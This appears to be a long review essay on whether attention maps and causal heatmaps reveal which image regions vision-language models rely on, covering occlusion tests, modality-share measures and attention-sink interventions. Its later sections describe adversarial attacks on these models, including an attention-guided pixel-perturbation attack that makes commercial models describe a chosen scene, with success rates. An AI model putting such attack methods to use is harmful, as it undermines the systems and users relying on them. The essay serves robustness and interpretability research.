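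On three other models, Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and InternVL3.5-8B, hiding cells selected with AnswerMap changed 45.8 to 51.1 percent of correct TextVQA answers, while hiding random cells changed 7.4 to 9.6 percent. AnswerMap's lead over occlusion shrank to less than one point on all three, so its main advantage there is that it needs 16 runs per map instead of 65. The deletion results for these models don't include attention, which matters because attention maps seem to vary a lot between models. Attention located the spot the model itself pointed to with an AUROC of 0.380 for the 4B model, which is worse than chance, and 0.634 for the 8B model.

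The security engineer can also read these percentages as success rates for a crude attack, in which someone covers an eighth of the image to change the answer to anything else. On TextVQA, using an attention map to choose what to cover would more than double the success rate of random placement, and using an occlusion map would raise it sixfold.

Whether covering a region changes the answer also depends on how stable the answer is. In the same test on "yes" answers from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in the picture, covering AnswerMap's region changed 41.0 percent of correct answers, and covering a random region changed 1.4 percent. For hallucinated objects, the figures were 69.5 and 11.2 percent. Covering a random region is therefore about eight times as likely to change a hallucinated "yes" as a correct one, which means the weakness lies in the answer as a whole rather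 than in one part of the picture.

### One patch at a time on chest X-rays

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan built causal maps for VLMs that answer questions about chest X-rays, such as whether the heart is enlarged. They divided each image into a 16 × 16 grid, covered each of the 256 patches in turn with a gray square, and recorded how much the model's margin in favor of its answer shrank. They compared this map with the attention from the last text token to the image, averaged over heads and over layers 10 to 20.

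They mainly tested MedGemma-4B, a medical VLM, and versions of it fine-tuned to answer consistently when someone rewords the question. They also tested LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B, for which they used a coarser 8 × 8 grid. The X-rays came from PadChest, a public collection in which radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings.

| Model | Correlation between attention and causal map | 95% interval | Causal effect inside the box | Attention inside the box |
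|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | −0.121 to −0.075 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, five layers tuned | −0.050 | −0.071 to −0.030 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | −0.168 | −0.190 to −0.146 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | −0.130 to −0.104 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | +0.117 to +0.156 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

The narrow intervals show that most of these correlations are reliably below zero, but they are weak. A correlation of −0.1 means that attention puts two randomly chosen patches in the right order roughly 47 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. An engineer would therefore gain little by inverting the map and using the low-attention patches instead.

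LLaVA-RAD is the only model whose attention correlates positively with the effect of hiding a patch, but those effects are tiny because the model gives the same answer without the image 99.1 percent of the time. Qwen3-VL puts 19.8 percent of its attention inside the radiologists' boxes, more than any other model here, but only 3.1 percent of the causal effect lies there. A radiologist would probably find its attention map the most convincing of the five, even though its answers depended mostly on other parts of the image.

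Sadanandan and Behzadan then tested six attribution methods on the MedGemma models, this time counting only the size of each patch's effect, not its direction. Raw attention, rollout, gradient-weighted attention and integrated gradients had correlations between −0.18 and −0.28. Winsor-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, had correlations within 0.06 of zero. RISE had a correlation of about 0.01, because hiding random parts of the image barely affected the models.

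The choice of gray could influence these results, although Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills and none produced a positive correlation. A pale square on a dark lung slightly resembles the cloudy areas that radiologists look for, so covering a patch may add false evidence as well as remove real evidence. Gray could also put integrated gradients at a disadvantage, because with a black baseline the method would assign little importance to dark areas, even though turning them gray changes the image a lot.

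On 300 questions from VinDr-CXR, another collection of X-rays, the correlations for the three MedGemma models were positive instead of negative, at 0.061, 0.061 and 0.053. The only consistent result across the two datasets is that attention contains very little information about which patches matter.

As controls, Sadanandan and Behzadan used two ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays, whose Grad-CAM maps matched radiologists' outlines significantly better than shuffled maps did. A map can therefore find the right anatomy in these images, which makes a failure on this test more informative. How strongly a good heatmap would correlate with the causal map is still unknown, because they report those correlations only for the VLMs.

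One of the classifiers also passed an insertion test, which starts from an image with its content removed, restores pixels from hottest to coldest on the map, and measures how quickly the prediction recovers. Its map scored 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order. The difference of 0.024 is statistically solid but small, and the largest VLM effect was the same size. Classifiers and VLMs therefore differ less than their pass or fail results suggest.

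CheXagent, a VLM built for chest X-rays, does not expose the attention needed for a map, so researchers tested its decisions directly. They covered the box a radiologist had drawn around the finding and compared the effect with that of covering a random region of the same size. On PadChest, the difference was 0.038, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.100, so covering the box had no clearly greater effect. On VinDr-CXR, the difference was 0.568 with gray and 0.692 with blur. CheXagent thus relied on the marked finding in VinDr-CXR but not detectably in PadChest, so testing only VinDr-CXR would have led to too favorable a conclusion.

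### Models trained to use what they attend to

Attention maps do much better in some models trained for the purpose. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) adds a small module, the visual grounder, to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. When its reasoning requires looking at the image, the model writes down what to check. The grounder then attends to the image and returns 32 vectors, which the model reads before it continues.

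During training, the grounder earned a reward when its attention matched a reference map from another vision-language model, but only if the final answer was right. Zhu and colleagues then hid the regions with the most attention and asked questions from V* Bench, which tests attention to fine details in photographs:

| Hidden regions | Accuracy (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | |
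| Random | 77.7 | −6.1 |
| Most attended by the grounder | 36.5 | −47.3 |

Hiding the attended regions did nearly eight times as much damage as hiding the same number of random ones. This is strong evidence that attention can locate regions that a model's answers depend on.

The masking experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary attention maps. The grounder's attention determines which visual details enter those 32 vectors, whereas an ordinary map averages over heads with many different functions. The benchmark also makes it easier for a map to beat random masking, because a question about one small object has a clear target that random masks will usually miss. Zhu and colleagues report the experiment only for the finished model, so it doesn't separate the effect of the attention reward from that of the added module. When they trained the model without that reward, its accuracy on V* Bench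 fell by only 1.2 points.

*NAS-PO* (2026) trains a VLM's attention along with its answers and compares the result with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards only the output. The test measures how often the answer changes when the 15 percent of patches with the most attention are removed, minus how often it changes when the 15 percent with the least are removed. The difference was 0.31 after attention training and 0.13 after GRPO, so even the GRPO model's attention separated influential patches from unimportant ones to some extent. But this test is easier than comparing the top patches with random ones, because a map can score well just by ranking empty sky last.

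The same pattern appears in image classifiers. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rewarded classifiers for concentrating their Grad-CAM maps inside outlines of the object. It reports that the resulting maps were over 35 percent more faithful than those from recent alternatives.

Some favorable results involve no special training. Mann and colleagues found no relation between the shape of attention and correct answers, but they report that hiding the 30 percent of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points. Hiding any 30 percent of an image is likely to cause some errors, so that drop alone doesn't show how well attention indicates which patches matter.

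*Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) averages attention over all heads and layers while models answer questions about charts, and reports that a deletion test confirmed the maps' faithfulness. This seems to conflict with the poor results for attention in *AnswerMap*, but the images are quite different. Much of a typical chart is blank, so a map that only separates ink from background could beat random deletion without identifying the bar or label that the answer came from. A stricter control would delete random regions that contain ink.

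### Missing information or a strange picture

A model that has never seen photographs with gray holes may fail because of the holes themselves. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. A new classifier trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed to recognize the objects was still there, but the original classifier couldn't use it in that form.

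ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy falls. By this measure, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than random at finding informative pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from several noisy copies of an image, were much better.

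Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining on a small artificial dataset in which only 4 of the 16 features carried information about the label. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Accuracy fell fairly quickly without retraining, which made the bad ranking look informative. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

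But ROAR measures how much information about the label a new model can still find in the damaged images, while the engineer wants to know how the deployed model reacts. The new model may learn to use evidence that the old one ignored, and its accuracy may not drop until every copy of a redundant clue is gone. Retraining a large VLM for every map would also take a great deal of compute.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that a map can get a better ROAR score while containing less information about the model. Suppose an image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the color of pixel 1. A map that shows which pixel a model relies on will mark pixel 1 for some models and pixel 2 for others. When it marks pixel 2, deleting that pixel leaves the label in the image. If a map instead marks pixel 1 for every model, deleting the marked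 pixel always removes the label, so this map gets a better score.

A similar effect appeared in practice. Blurring a map cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image datasets. Blurred maps also scored better in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant designed to reduce ROAR's biases.

The likely reason is the shape of the deleted area. Song and colleagues removed a random half of each bird photograph, without using any knowledge of the model, and retrained the classifier. It reached 71 percent accuracy when they removed scattered pixels, but only 28 percent when they removed a single rectangle, because a rectangle can hide a whole bird.

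A random control should therefore match the shape of the deleted region as well as its size. *AnswerMap* matches the number of cells, but its map multiplies row scores by column scores, which tends to select cells that share rows and columns. Deleting such a group may do more damage than deleting eight scattered cells. The effect is probably smaller with large cells than with single pixels, and it seems unlikely to account for the whole gap between 53.4 and 8.2 percent.

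Changing the fill is a partial remedy. In *AnswerMap*, blurring the cells instead of graying them out changed the TextVQA results by at most about one point, so the ranking of the maps doesn't depend on the color gray. Another option is to remove patches. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) points out that any fill color can bias a classifier's prediction, but a vision transformer can process an image with some of its tokens left out. With a VLM, the experimenter would have to drop the patches before the encoder, because after encoding the remaining tokens may already contain information from the dropped ones.

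One result in *AnswerMap* suggests that covering part of an image can mislead a VLM more than removing all of it. *AnswerMap* examined correct TextVQA answers that stayed the same when the whole image was deleted, presumably because the model could guess them from the question. Covering AnswerMap's 8 cells still changed 22.0 percent of these answers. The reported percentages are consistent with 9 of 41 questions, so the estimate is rough, but the figure for Qwen3-VL-8B was higher, at 31.1 percent.

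If covering a region changes the answer but removing the whole image does not, the model did not strictly need that region. It may have tried to read a half-covered word and reported the fragment, whereas without the image it fell back on a sensible guess. This makes the test a flawed measure of importance, but the result is still useful to an engineer because a person with a sticker could cause the same error.

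### Needed, enough or harmful

Deletion tests measure whether a region is necessary for the answer, so they miss redundant evidence, such as the total printed twice on the invoice. This appears to happen often with attention maps. According to *AnswerMap*'s summary, *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that attention's faithfulness varies between inputs, and that in one common pattern no attended region is necessary by itself.

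In that mode, a causal map made by hiding one patch at a time would be nearly blank, and its correlation with attention would be close to zero even if the model used everything it attended to. This could partly explain the weak correlation on chest X-rays, since many findings extend over several of the 256 patches.

Redundancy may also explain why AnswerMap beats occlusion on the deletion test, even though occlusion measures necessity, as the test does, and AnswerMap measures sufficiency. Occlusion covers one cell at a time, while the deletion test covers eight. If a shop's name extends over three cells and any two are enough to read it, occlusion gives all three a low score. AnswerMap can give all three a high score, so the deletion test can cover them together, which changes the answer.

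Causal tracing measures something closer to sufficiency inside the model. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, applied it to CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. They ran CLIP on a clean picture and on a copy with added noise, then ran the noisy copy again with one token's vector at one layer replaced by its clean version. The token's causal contribution is

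$$\Gamma=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{noisy}}}{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{noisy}}}$$

where *s* is the matching score. If noise lowers the score from 0.30 to 0.20 and restoring one token brings it back to 0.27, that token's contribution is 0.7.

They compared each token's contribution with the overlap between its patch and a box around the object described in the text, such as "the lady with the blue shirt". Across 100 samples, the correlation was 0.062. In six larger VLMs, with two ways of corrupting the picture, it ranged from −0.022 to 0.091. Yet in Qwen-2.5, the strongest token restored an average of 54 percent of the lost score after one kind of corruption and 80 percent after the other.

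These results don't show that the models ignored the lady, because the encoder mixes patches and a background token may already carry information about her when the experimenter restores it. Such a token can determine the answer even when covering its patch of pixels would change nothing. This is a problem for any heatmap that assigns a deep-layer score to the token's original patch, because an attacker can change only the pixels.

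The measure of overlap also makes the evidence harder to interpret. It divides the area that the patch and the box share by the total area they cover together. A patch that lies entirely inside a box the size of 20 patches therefore scores only 0.05. Kumar S and colleagues describe a token with a contribution of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, which they interpret as decisive but with little connection to the object. A patch in the middle of the object could have the same overlap. If they pooled the images, differences in box size would also tend to weaken the correlation. They also observed that other high-ranking tokens had no overlap at all, which is better evidence that decisive tokens can lie outside the object.

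A region can also matter because it lowers the model's confidence in its answer. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) checked whether maps correctly show if a feature raises or lowers that confidence. The test removed the feature with the largest weight and recorded a violation if confidence changed in the opposite direction from what the map implied. Attention weights are always positive, so for an attention map a violation means that removing the top region made the model more confident in its answer.

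To avoid relying on one kind of deletion, they averaged over three: taking the feature out of the input, setting the attention on it to zero, and replacing it with an empty vector. On VQA 2.0, a large set of questions about photographs, they found these violation rates for models of that period:

| Score | Violations |
|---|---|
| Attention alone | 40% |
| Attention times the sign of its gradient | 27% |
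| Attention times the size of its gradient | 25% |
| Attention times its gradient | 6% |

The rate would have been 50 percent if attention contained no information about direction and removal raised and lowered confidence equally often. So even the region with the most attention was only a little more likely to support the answer than to oppose it. Some of these violations may be trivial, because the test counts a tiny rise in confidence the same as a large one. But multiplying by the gradient removed most of them, which suggests that attention's lack of a sign was the main problem. Liu and colleagues also found that attention could have many violations and still do well on two standard measures that remove or keep features in order of importance.

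*AnswerMap*'s deletion test can't reveal opposing regions either, because it counts correct answers that change, and covering a region that is evidence against the correct answer makes the model more likely to keep that answer. Patch 3 in the three-patch example is such a region, and an attacker could flip the decision by making it more prominent. On the invoice, it might be a faint "418" that the model almost reads as "478". To find such places, the engineer needs a signed causal map, which also records when covering a patch makes the model more confident, followed by an attack that tries to strengthen the content of those patches.

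## Whether the image or the text steers the answer

Causal maps and attention maps both rank image patches against one another, so neither shows how much the image as a whole matters to the answer. LLaVA-RAD almost always gave the same answer without the X-ray, yet its attention maps still have bright and dark spots.

Rescaling a heatmap hides the problem, because it discards the image's share of all attention. Suppose an image has four patches, and two models attend to it as follows:

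| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all attention, model A | 30% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Share of all attention, model B | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Heatmap of either model | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 100% |

The softmax can shift attention from the image to the text without changing the heatmap. If the attention logit of every text token rises by 3.9, the image's share of attention drops from 50 to 2 percent, but the heatmap stays the same because it compares patches only with other patches. Enrichment scores and rank correlations with a causal map have the same limitation.

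### Attention shares

Even when reported next to the heatmap, the image's share of attention can support opposite conclusions about whether the image or the text dominates. In *When Language Overrules*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of expert-level questions chosen to be hard to answer from text alone. In the last two layers, the image received 54.4 percent of the attention to the input, yet the average text token received 33 times as much as the average image token. Both figures are correct because the image has dozens of tokens for each text token.

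Neither figure shows how much the answer depends on the image. Wu and colleagues sorted questions into five groups by how strongly LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention favored text tokens, then removed the images. Accuracy fell from 30 to 10 percent in the group where attention favored text most, and rose from 15 to 20 percent in the group where it favored text least. The images seemed to matter most where the model attended to them least. However, the reported accuracies are all multiples of 5 percent, so each group may have had as few as 20 questions, and the drop from 30 to 10 percent may reflect only four of them.

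In a more convincing experiment, they removed 90 percent of LLaVA's visual tokens, using attention-based methods to choose which to keep. The ratio of attention on the average text token to attention on the average image token fell from 15.6 to 3.5, but accuracy barely changed, going from 33.2 to 33.7 percent. So the balance of attention can change a lot with little effect on accuracy. Removing tokens at random lowered accuracy to 30.3 percent, so attention did help somewhat in choosing which to keep.

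### Shares based on the output

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, measured how much each modality changes the output instead. Their method hides random sets of words and image patches and estimates a Shapley value φ for each piece. The text's share is

$$\text{T-SHAP}=\frac{\sum_{\text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{\text{text}}|\phi_j|+\sum_{\text{image}}|\phi_j|}$$

and the image has the rest. If two words have values of 0.3 and −0.1 and two patches have values of 0.15 and −0.05, the text's share is 0.4/0.6, or 67 percent. The absolute values ensure that evidence against an answer counts as use of that modality. To keep the comparison fair, Parcalabescu and Frank cut the image into about as many patches as the text has tokens, usually 16.

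Earlier measures compared accuracy with and without the image, which doesn't work when the model's original answer is wrong. A model that misreads a 3 on an invoice as an 8 has used the image, but removing the image cannot lower its accuracy on that question. MM-SHAP avoids this problem because its calculation does not depend on whether the answer is right. For individual examples, its correlation with accuracy was mostly about 0.02.

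The first models tested differed in which modality they favored. On VALSE, a benchmark that pairs images with correct and subtly wrong captions, the text's average share for correct captions was 50.7 percent in CLIP, 41.9 percent in LXMERT, and 56 to 62 percent in four versions of ALBEF. The share also depended on the input. For MSCOCO photographs, LXMERT's text share was 35.5 percent with the right caption and 62.8 percent with a random one.

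Two years later, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended the method to models that write their answers. They averaged the shares over all the tokens in an answer and tested four 7-billion-parameter models on 100 examples per dataset. In the MSCOCO task, the model chose which of two captions fitted a photograph.

| Model | Text share, VQA answer | Text share, explanation of that answer | Text share, MSCOCO | Accuracy, MSCOCO |
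|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 88% | 99% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | 96% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 92% | 100% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 87% | 100% |

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that these models rely heavily on text, though less so when they explain an answer than when they give it. But the last two columns show that the image can decide the answer even when its share is only 4 percent and the text's is 96 percent. When the wrong caption belongs to another photograph, as in the earlier MM-SHAP experiments, a model that ignored the image could do no better than guess. These models were almost always right, so the image must have decided their answers.

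The way Shapley values divide credit can explain this. Suppose a model answers "418" only if it can see the printed total and both words of the question "Total amount?" Hiding any one of these removes the answer, so each gets a third of the credit, and the two words together get 67 percent. If the question had nine essential words, the text's share would be 90 percent. Cutting the image into more patches does not raise the image's share if only one patch contains the total. An attacker who repaints that patch can change the answer, whatever the text's share.

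### Attention to the system prompt

The text in these measurements usually includes a start-of-text marker and a system prompt with general instructions, which the VLM receives before the image. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which these opening tokens often received more than 70 percent of the attention. Much of that attention goes to attention sinks.

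They tested whether this imbalance contributes to a common error, answering "yes" whatever the picture shows. In the last 8 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers, they took all attention away from the opening tokens and divided it between the image and the question in proportion to what each already had. If the shares were 70 percent for the opening tokens, 10 for the image and 20 for the question, the image would then have 33 percent and the question 67.

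| Benchmark | True answer is "yes" | Model says "yes", before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 50.0% | 95.4% → 75.4% | 53.4% → 57.9% |
| HallusionBench | 42.2% | 89.8% → 59.6% | 45.6% → 53.3% |
| NaturalBench | 50.0% | 85.7% → 66.7% | 60.2% → 66.0% |
| POPE, misleading objects | 50.0% | 57.9% → 45.5% | 82.2% → 85.1% |
| POPE, random objects | 50.0% | 49.7% → 42.0% | 90.4% → 88.7% |
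| MME | 50.0% | 42.3% → 29.0% | 79.0% → 72.8% |

Removing the attention without giving it to anything else made little difference. On HallusionBench, giving all the freed attention to the image raised accuracy to 51.5 percent, while giving it all to the question raised accuracy to 58.0 percent. A method that only increases attention to the image would miss the larger gain from the question.

Chan and colleagues suggest that attention to the opening tokens makes the model rely on a coarse summary of its input. Relying on that summary would hurt on questions about small details and help on MME, where many questions are about whole scenes or famous landmarks. The table fits at least as well with a simpler explanation, that the intervention made "no" more likely everywhere, which helped where the model had been saying "yes" too often and hurt where it had not. On NaturalBench questions with the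 answers A and B instead of yes and no, accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. In one example, the intervention changed the model's answer about whether a strawberry pizza was a normal scene, although the model's explanation described the topping as unusual both times.

Either way, the experiment shows that a change can affect the model's answer without appearing in a heatmap. Within each attention head, the intervention multiplies every visual token's weight by the same number. The head's normalized heatmap at the first altered layer therefore stays the same, even when the answer goes from "yes" to "no".

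The finding may not apply widely. The same redistribution did not consistently improve the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, and it never raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy by more than half a point.

### When earlier words outweigh the image

A model's own reasoning is also text, and it can override the image. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, let models reason about an image, then swapped in a similar one with a different correct answer. They added a sentence in the model's voice about checking the image again and let the model continue. Across 800 image pairs, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered correctly for the new image 34.1 percent of the time, compared with 88.8 percent when given only that image. When the user asked the model to look again in a new turn, accuracy recovered to 85.4 percent.

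The model could therefore read the image in both cases, but it used the image to different degrees. Shi and colleagues found that the user's request substantially raised attention to the visual tokens, while the model's own remark raised it only slightly. Unlike in the token-removal experiment, the image's share of attention here changed with its influence. The result also means that the image's influence can change during a single answer. Changing the total on the invoice before the model starts reasoning could be much more effective than changing it afterwards, although an attacker could rarely change it that late.

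### Which modality is easier to attack

A modality that accounts for a large share of the output is not necessarily easy to attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats overreliance on one modality and unequal vulnerability between modalities as separate weaknesses. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) measures unequal vulnerability directly by letting an attacker make the worst possible change to one modality while the others stay clean. Standard models were vulnerable even when the clean modalities outnumbered the attacked one.

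Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, explain how the two weaknesses interact. They study classifiers with a separate encoder for each modality and a linear layer that combines them. Let *M* be the model's lead for the correct class over its closest rival, $c_m$ the weight that the final layer gives to modality *m*, and $\tau_m$ the fastest rate at which that modality's evidence can change with its input. An attack on modality *m* alone cannot succeed unless its size is at least

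$$\frac{M}{c_m\,\tau_m}$$

Suppose the lead is 6. If vision has a weight of 3 and a rate of 1, a successful attack on it must have size at least 2. If sound has a weight of 2 and a rate of 4, the minimum is 0.75. The guarantee is weaker for sound, even though the model relies more on vision, because it depends on how fragile each modality is as well as how much the model relies on it.

On Kinetics Sounds, a set of video clips with sound, attacks on the audio were more effective than attacks on the picture, both with ordinary training and with three methods meant to make models robust. Yang and colleagues attribute such gaps to models relying more on a fragile modality. They add that relying heavily on one modality also weakens robustness indirectly, because the model learns less from the other modality and an attack has a smaller margin to overcome.

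Comparing modalities this way requires a common unit, and a change of size 1 in a sound recording has no obvious equivalent in a picture. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, avoid the problem by attacking the encoded features and limiting each change to a fixed fraction λ of the features' length. Their training method is called VARMAT. It starts from the first-order estimate of an attack's effect, which here gives a loss increase for modality *m* of about

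$$\lambda\,\|x_m\|\,\|\nabla_{x_m}\mathcal{L}\|$$

where $x_m$ stands for the features and $\nabla_{x_m}\mathcal{L}$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to them. For example, video features of length 10 with a gradient of 0.3 score 3, and text features of length 4 with a gradient of 0.5 score 2, before multiplying by λ. Video is then the more vulnerable modality even though its gradient is smaller. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass.

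VARMAT adds the gradient lengths of all modalities to the training loss, which trains the model to keep them small. Zhang and colleagues tested it on sentiment, humor and digit recognition, with combinations of video or images, text and audio. They report gains of 12.73, 22.21 and 11.19 percentage points on the three datasets in robustness, defined as the share of examples the model classifies correctly both with and without the attack. These are the best results for each dataset across several attacks and four underlying training methods. With another of these training methods, the largest gain on the sentiment data was 4.52 points. In the best result on digits, robustness rose from 1.55 to only 12.74 percent, and accuracy without an attack fell from 67.72 to 62.16 percent.

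The gains are weak evidence that the estimate identifies the vulnerable modality. VARMAT leaves out the feature length and penalizes every modality's gradient. Penalizing only the most vulnerable modality's gradient worked less well. The benefit may come mostly from smaller gradients overall, which would fit Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that a network's average gradient size correlates with its average vulnerability.

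A more direct test divided the attacker's budget among the modalities according to the estimate. Against an undefended sentiment model, this lowered robustness to 21.69 percent, from 22.87 percent with an even split. The difference was larger for some trained models, up to 8.1 points on the same data. So the estimate helps an attacker divide a budget, though sometimes only slightly. Zhang and colleagues also attacked one modality at a time and found clear differences between them, but they don't report whether the estimate ranked the modalities in the same order as those attacks, which would be the natural way to test a predictor.

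One of their results is also a reason not to use the estimate as a training target. Models trained to minimize the full product, including feature length, looked very robust to attacks on features, scoring 73 to 76 percent. Under attacks on the raw inputs, the same models scored between 3 and 30 percent, while VARMAT scored between 10 and 54, so a low estimate no longer meant that a model was hard to attack.

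No study seems to measure both how much each modality contributes and how vulnerable it is to attack in a VLM that generates written answers. The models of Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues are classifiers. An attack on a VLM's text also usually replaces whole words instead of making small numerical changes, so it is hard to define a fair attack budget for the two modalities. The engineer can at least run the invoice question without the image. If the answer stays the same, the heatmap is weak evidence of where it came from. But the image may still be open to attack, because a model that can guess the usual total from the question might repeat a different total printed in the margin.

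## Attacks aimed at high-attention regions

If attention marks the places where a model is easiest to attack, the same attack should succeed more often on high-attention regions than on random or low-attention ones. Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on VLMs in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*. Their attack alters a photograph so that the model describes a different scene, such as two giraffes near a beige building. It can change each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. An attack counts as a success if another language model rates the similarity between the description and the target text above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

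The attacker has no access to the internals of the target models, several of which are commercial, so it takes the attention map from an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as that model captions the original photograph. The map stays the same throughout the attack.

### Attention and the effect of one small change

Before running full attacks, Kwak and colleagues checked whether attention predicts the effect of a small local change. They combined 10 photographs with 5 target texts and picked 20 random regions for each of the 50 pairs. In each of these 1,000 regions, they took one gradient step and recorded how much the attack's loss changed. At most layers of LLaVA-7B, LLaVA-13B and Qwen3-VL-8B, the loss changed more when the region had more attention.

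All 1,000 regions come from ten photographs, so a significance test that treats them as independent would overstate the evidence. If the maps came from captions of those photographs, as they do in the full attack, there were only ten different maps per layer for each model.

Kwak and colleagues also chose the layer with the highest correlation after seeing the results. It was the 17th in LLaVA-7B, the 6th in LLaVA-13B and the 29th in Qwen3-VL-8B. Choosing the best of several dozen layers inflates the correlation, and these three choices are little help in picking a layer for a different model.

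The experiment also provides little evidence about larger changes. It uses a single small step, the case the first-order bound covers, so the result mainly shows that attention correlates with gradient size. The gradient may also come from a different model than the attention map, because the loss compares an image embedding with a text embedding, and in the full attack both come from CLIP-type models.

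### Bright, random and dim regions

The full attack, SAGA, targets a series of regions, starting with those that receive the most attention. To test whether attention matters, Kwak and colleagues kept the schedule and changed only how they chose the regions. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Regions attacked | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|
| High attention | 51.8% | 64.8% |
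| Random | 47.2% | 62.9% |
| Low attention | 46.2% | 60.5% |

High-attention regions come first on both models, but the margins are small enough that sampling error matters. Kwak and colleagues state that they ran each method on 1,000 pairs of images and target texts. If that holds for this comparison too, the standard error of a difference between two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{1000}}$$

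or about 2.2 percentage points here. The differences and their 95 percent intervals are then:

| Difference in points | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|
| High attention minus random | 4.6 (0.2 to 9.0) | 1.9 (−2.3 to 6.1) |
| High attention minus low | 5.6 (1.2 to 10.0) | 4.3 (0.1 to 8.5) |
| Random minus low attention | 1.0 (−3.4 to 5.4) | 2.4 (−1.9 to 6.7) |

The advantage over random regions is barely distinguishable from zero on Gemini and indistinguishable from zero on Qwen. A study using separate samples would need about 10,000 images per placement to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one on Qwen.

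These intervals may be somewhat too wide, because they treat the results as separate samples when the attacks probably used the same photographs. A paired analysis would count only the photographs on which one placement succeeded and the other failed. On Qwen, the 1.9-point difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only if fewer than about 94 in 1,000 photographs were of this kind. On the other hand, the intervals leave out other sources of chance, such as which random regions the attack drew.

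Kwak and colleagues' results support the claim that high-attention regions are probably somewhat better targets than low-attention ones for this attack, which is weaker than their conclusion that attention identifies vulnerable regions. The low-attention version had 89 percent of the high-attention version's success rate on Gemini and 93 percent on Qwen, so a security engineer would be badly mistaken to treat low-attention regions as safe.

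The true difference between high- and low-attention regions could be larger than this comparison suggests. SAGA starts with the tenth of patches that have the highest attention and widens in stages until every patch is eligible. If the low-attention schedule widens in the same way, the two attacks eventually target some of the same regions.

Attention also seems to account for less than half of SAGA's improvement over earlier attacks. The earlier M-Attack, which samples regions at random across the whole image, succeeded 36 percent of the time on Gemini. SAGA's schedule with random regions reached 47.2 percent, and adding attention raised that to 51.8 percent. On Qwen the corresponding figures are 57, 62.9 and 64.8 percent. On both models, SAGA kept roughly 70 to 75 percent of its gain over M-Attack when the regions were random.

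The model that supplies the attention map may also matter. Kwak and colleagues attacked Qwen3-VL-235B using maps from three other models, and succeeded 65 percent of the time with Qwen3-VL-8B's map, 63 percent with LLaVA-13B's and 61 percent with LLaVA-7B's. Attacks on random regions succeeded 62.9 percent of the time, so neither LLaVA map gave a visible advantage. The differences are within sampling error, but they fit poorly with Kwak and colleagues' suggestion that attention maps capture weaknesses shared by models in general. They fit better with a small benefit that depends on using a map from a closely related model.

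### Staying on the brightest region

If the brightest region were the weakest point of the image, an attacker should do well by spending the whole effort there. Kwak and colleagues tried this on four models:

| Attack success rate | Llama 4 Maverick | Grok 4 Fast | Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
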